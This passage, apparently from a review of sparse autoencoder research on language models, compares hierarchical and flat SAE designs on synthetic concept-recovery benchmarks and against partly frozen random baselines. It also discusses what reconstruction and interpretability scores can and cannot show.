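Cao and colleagues conclude that the Tree SAE scales better, but its advantage shrinks as the dictionary grows. They also raised L0 in proportion to dictionary size, from 8 to 32 to 64, so the test can't separate the effect of a small dictionary from that of few active features. Hierarchical designs are meant to help most in large dictionaries, where absorption and splitting are worst, but the Tree SAE only matched Matryoshka there on these measures.

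### Recovering thousands of known concepts

We have no list of the true concepts in a real language model, so none of these scores can measure how many concepts an SAE has found. *SynthSAEBench* instead generates artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three further levels, with four children per parent, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 concepts. The other 5,504 concepts have no hierarchy.

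A child concept can occur only with its parent, and never with a sibling. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger. Some concepts are far more common than others, and concepts in different trees are randomly correlated. Inputs contain 34 concepts on average. The concepts' directions overlap, and a typical concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

The benchmark's creators trained five types of SAE with 4,096 features each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five seeds for each setting. A dictionary this size is too small to hold all the concepts, as is probably true of SAEs trained on language models. They computed the MCC and an F1 score, which measures how accurately each feature detects the concept it matches best.

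Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, even though they explained relatively little variance. MP-SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell between these two on both features and reconstruction.

The best Matryoshka F1 score was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the information was available but the SAEs did not extract all of it. A higher L0 made features miss fewer cases but fire by mistake more often.

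This is good evidence that nested training can improve individual features, because the correct answers are known and the result held across seeds. It also held when the researchers changed the correlations, made concepts rarer, or used deeper trees with two children per parent and six levels below the root. But the data suits Matryoshka SAEs in two ways. A child concept never appears without its parent, a pattern that may be rarer in real text. The 128 tree roots are also the most common concepts in the data, and the smallest prefix had exactly 128 features, enough to represent every root. A prefix of 50 or 500 features might do worse.

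The test also scores features without checking links, and it didn't include the expert H-SAE, the forest HSAE or the Tree SAE.

### Why good reconstruction can mislead

MP-SAE's result seems to conflict with its success on the small artificial tree. That tree had 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, enough room to keep concepts on different levels orthogonal. In *SynthSAEBench*, thousands of directions have to overlap.

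The researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to test the effect of overlap between concepts. Concepts overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and the other SAEs explained less variance in that case, as expected from a harder problem. MP-SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 scores fell.

A possible explanation is that MP-SAE repeatedly searches for the vector that best matches the remaining error. When thousands of vectors share a few hundred dimensions, one of them will nearly always point partly towards that error, even if the concept it represents is absent. Choosing it improves the reconstruction but adds a false feature. An ordinary encoder scores all features once, so it has fewer chances to add false features this way.

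The results on GPT-2 small follow the same pattern. Of the four designs Cao and colleagues tested, MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but scored worst on absorption, splitting and interpretability. Whether a hierarchical SAE explains more or less variance than a flat one is therefore poor evidence about the quality of its features.

### Checks against partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score if training can't change some of its parts. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

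- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting vectors, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random rows, and the thresholds and decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen versions came close to normal SAEs. A soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal one. On RAVEL, it matched or beat the normal SAE, scoring up to 0.78. A soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the normal one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

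A soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot, though, so it is less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction orthogonal to that starting direction. Even a small learned component can matter a great deal if the feature fires strongly, as with the "short" feature in the first-letter task.

The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and their results were mixed. With a frozen decoder, BatchTopK scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL at the higher L0 values, below the normal SAE's 0.72 to 0.74. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal version. But on sparse probing with one feature, the frozen-decoder BatchTopK SAE matched the normal one at 0.70.

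Chanin's shuffled decoder helps explain the difference. Sparse probing doesn't use decoder vectors directly, so a frozen decoder can affect it only by changing what the encoder learns. The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for this test, and its score of 0.65, not far below 0.70, suggests that a large dictionary will often contain a feature that happens to track a given concept. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

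These checks on Gemma and Llama activations didn't include hierarchical SAEs, but they affect how to interpret comparisons between hierarchical and flat designs. If a partly random SAE can nearly match a normal one on interpretability, the Tree SAE and Matryoshka SAE could have similar scores despite having quite different features. A frozen version of each hierarchical design would show which of its scores depend on what it learns. For a Tree SAE, the most informative version might train the features while keeping random parent links fixed, since that would test the hierarchy itself.

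### When SAEs recover the truth

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs, including Matryoshka, on artificial data. They generated 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, mostly the common ones. Matryoshka found slightly more concepts of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

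Matryoshka had no advantage over BatchTopK here, although it was the best design in *SynthSAEBench*. The most obvious difference is that these concepts had no hierarchy, so nested training had no parent features to preserve. The directions also overlapped more than twice as much as they did there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. Removing the trees from *SynthSAEBench* and leaving everything else unchanged would be a better test.

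In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) later found that recovery depends heavily on such choices. They generated 16 kinds of artificial data in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 concepts, and varied how unevenly the concepts occurred. Six SAE designs, including Matryoshka and MP-SAE, generally recovered the concepts well when there were few of them and they occurred about equally often. Recovery fell sharply as the number of concepts or the imbalance grew.

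With equally common concepts, TopK's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions when there were 3,072 concepts, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. In the data from Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered 99.9% of equally common concepts despite having twice as many concepts per dimension as the hardest of these settings, so that ratio alone can't explain the failures. The number of concepts present at once (60 instead of 20) and the amount of training data may also matter. Choi and colleagues note that nobody knows which artificial setting best resembles a real model.

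Their own method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best sparse activations separately for each input. It recovered nearly all the concepts in all 16 settings. Choosing features more flexibly can evidently improve recovery as well as harm it, which complicates the lesson from MP-SAE. ConSDL's dictionary and the data were both flat, so the results don't show whether the method would keep a parent feature active when a child is present.
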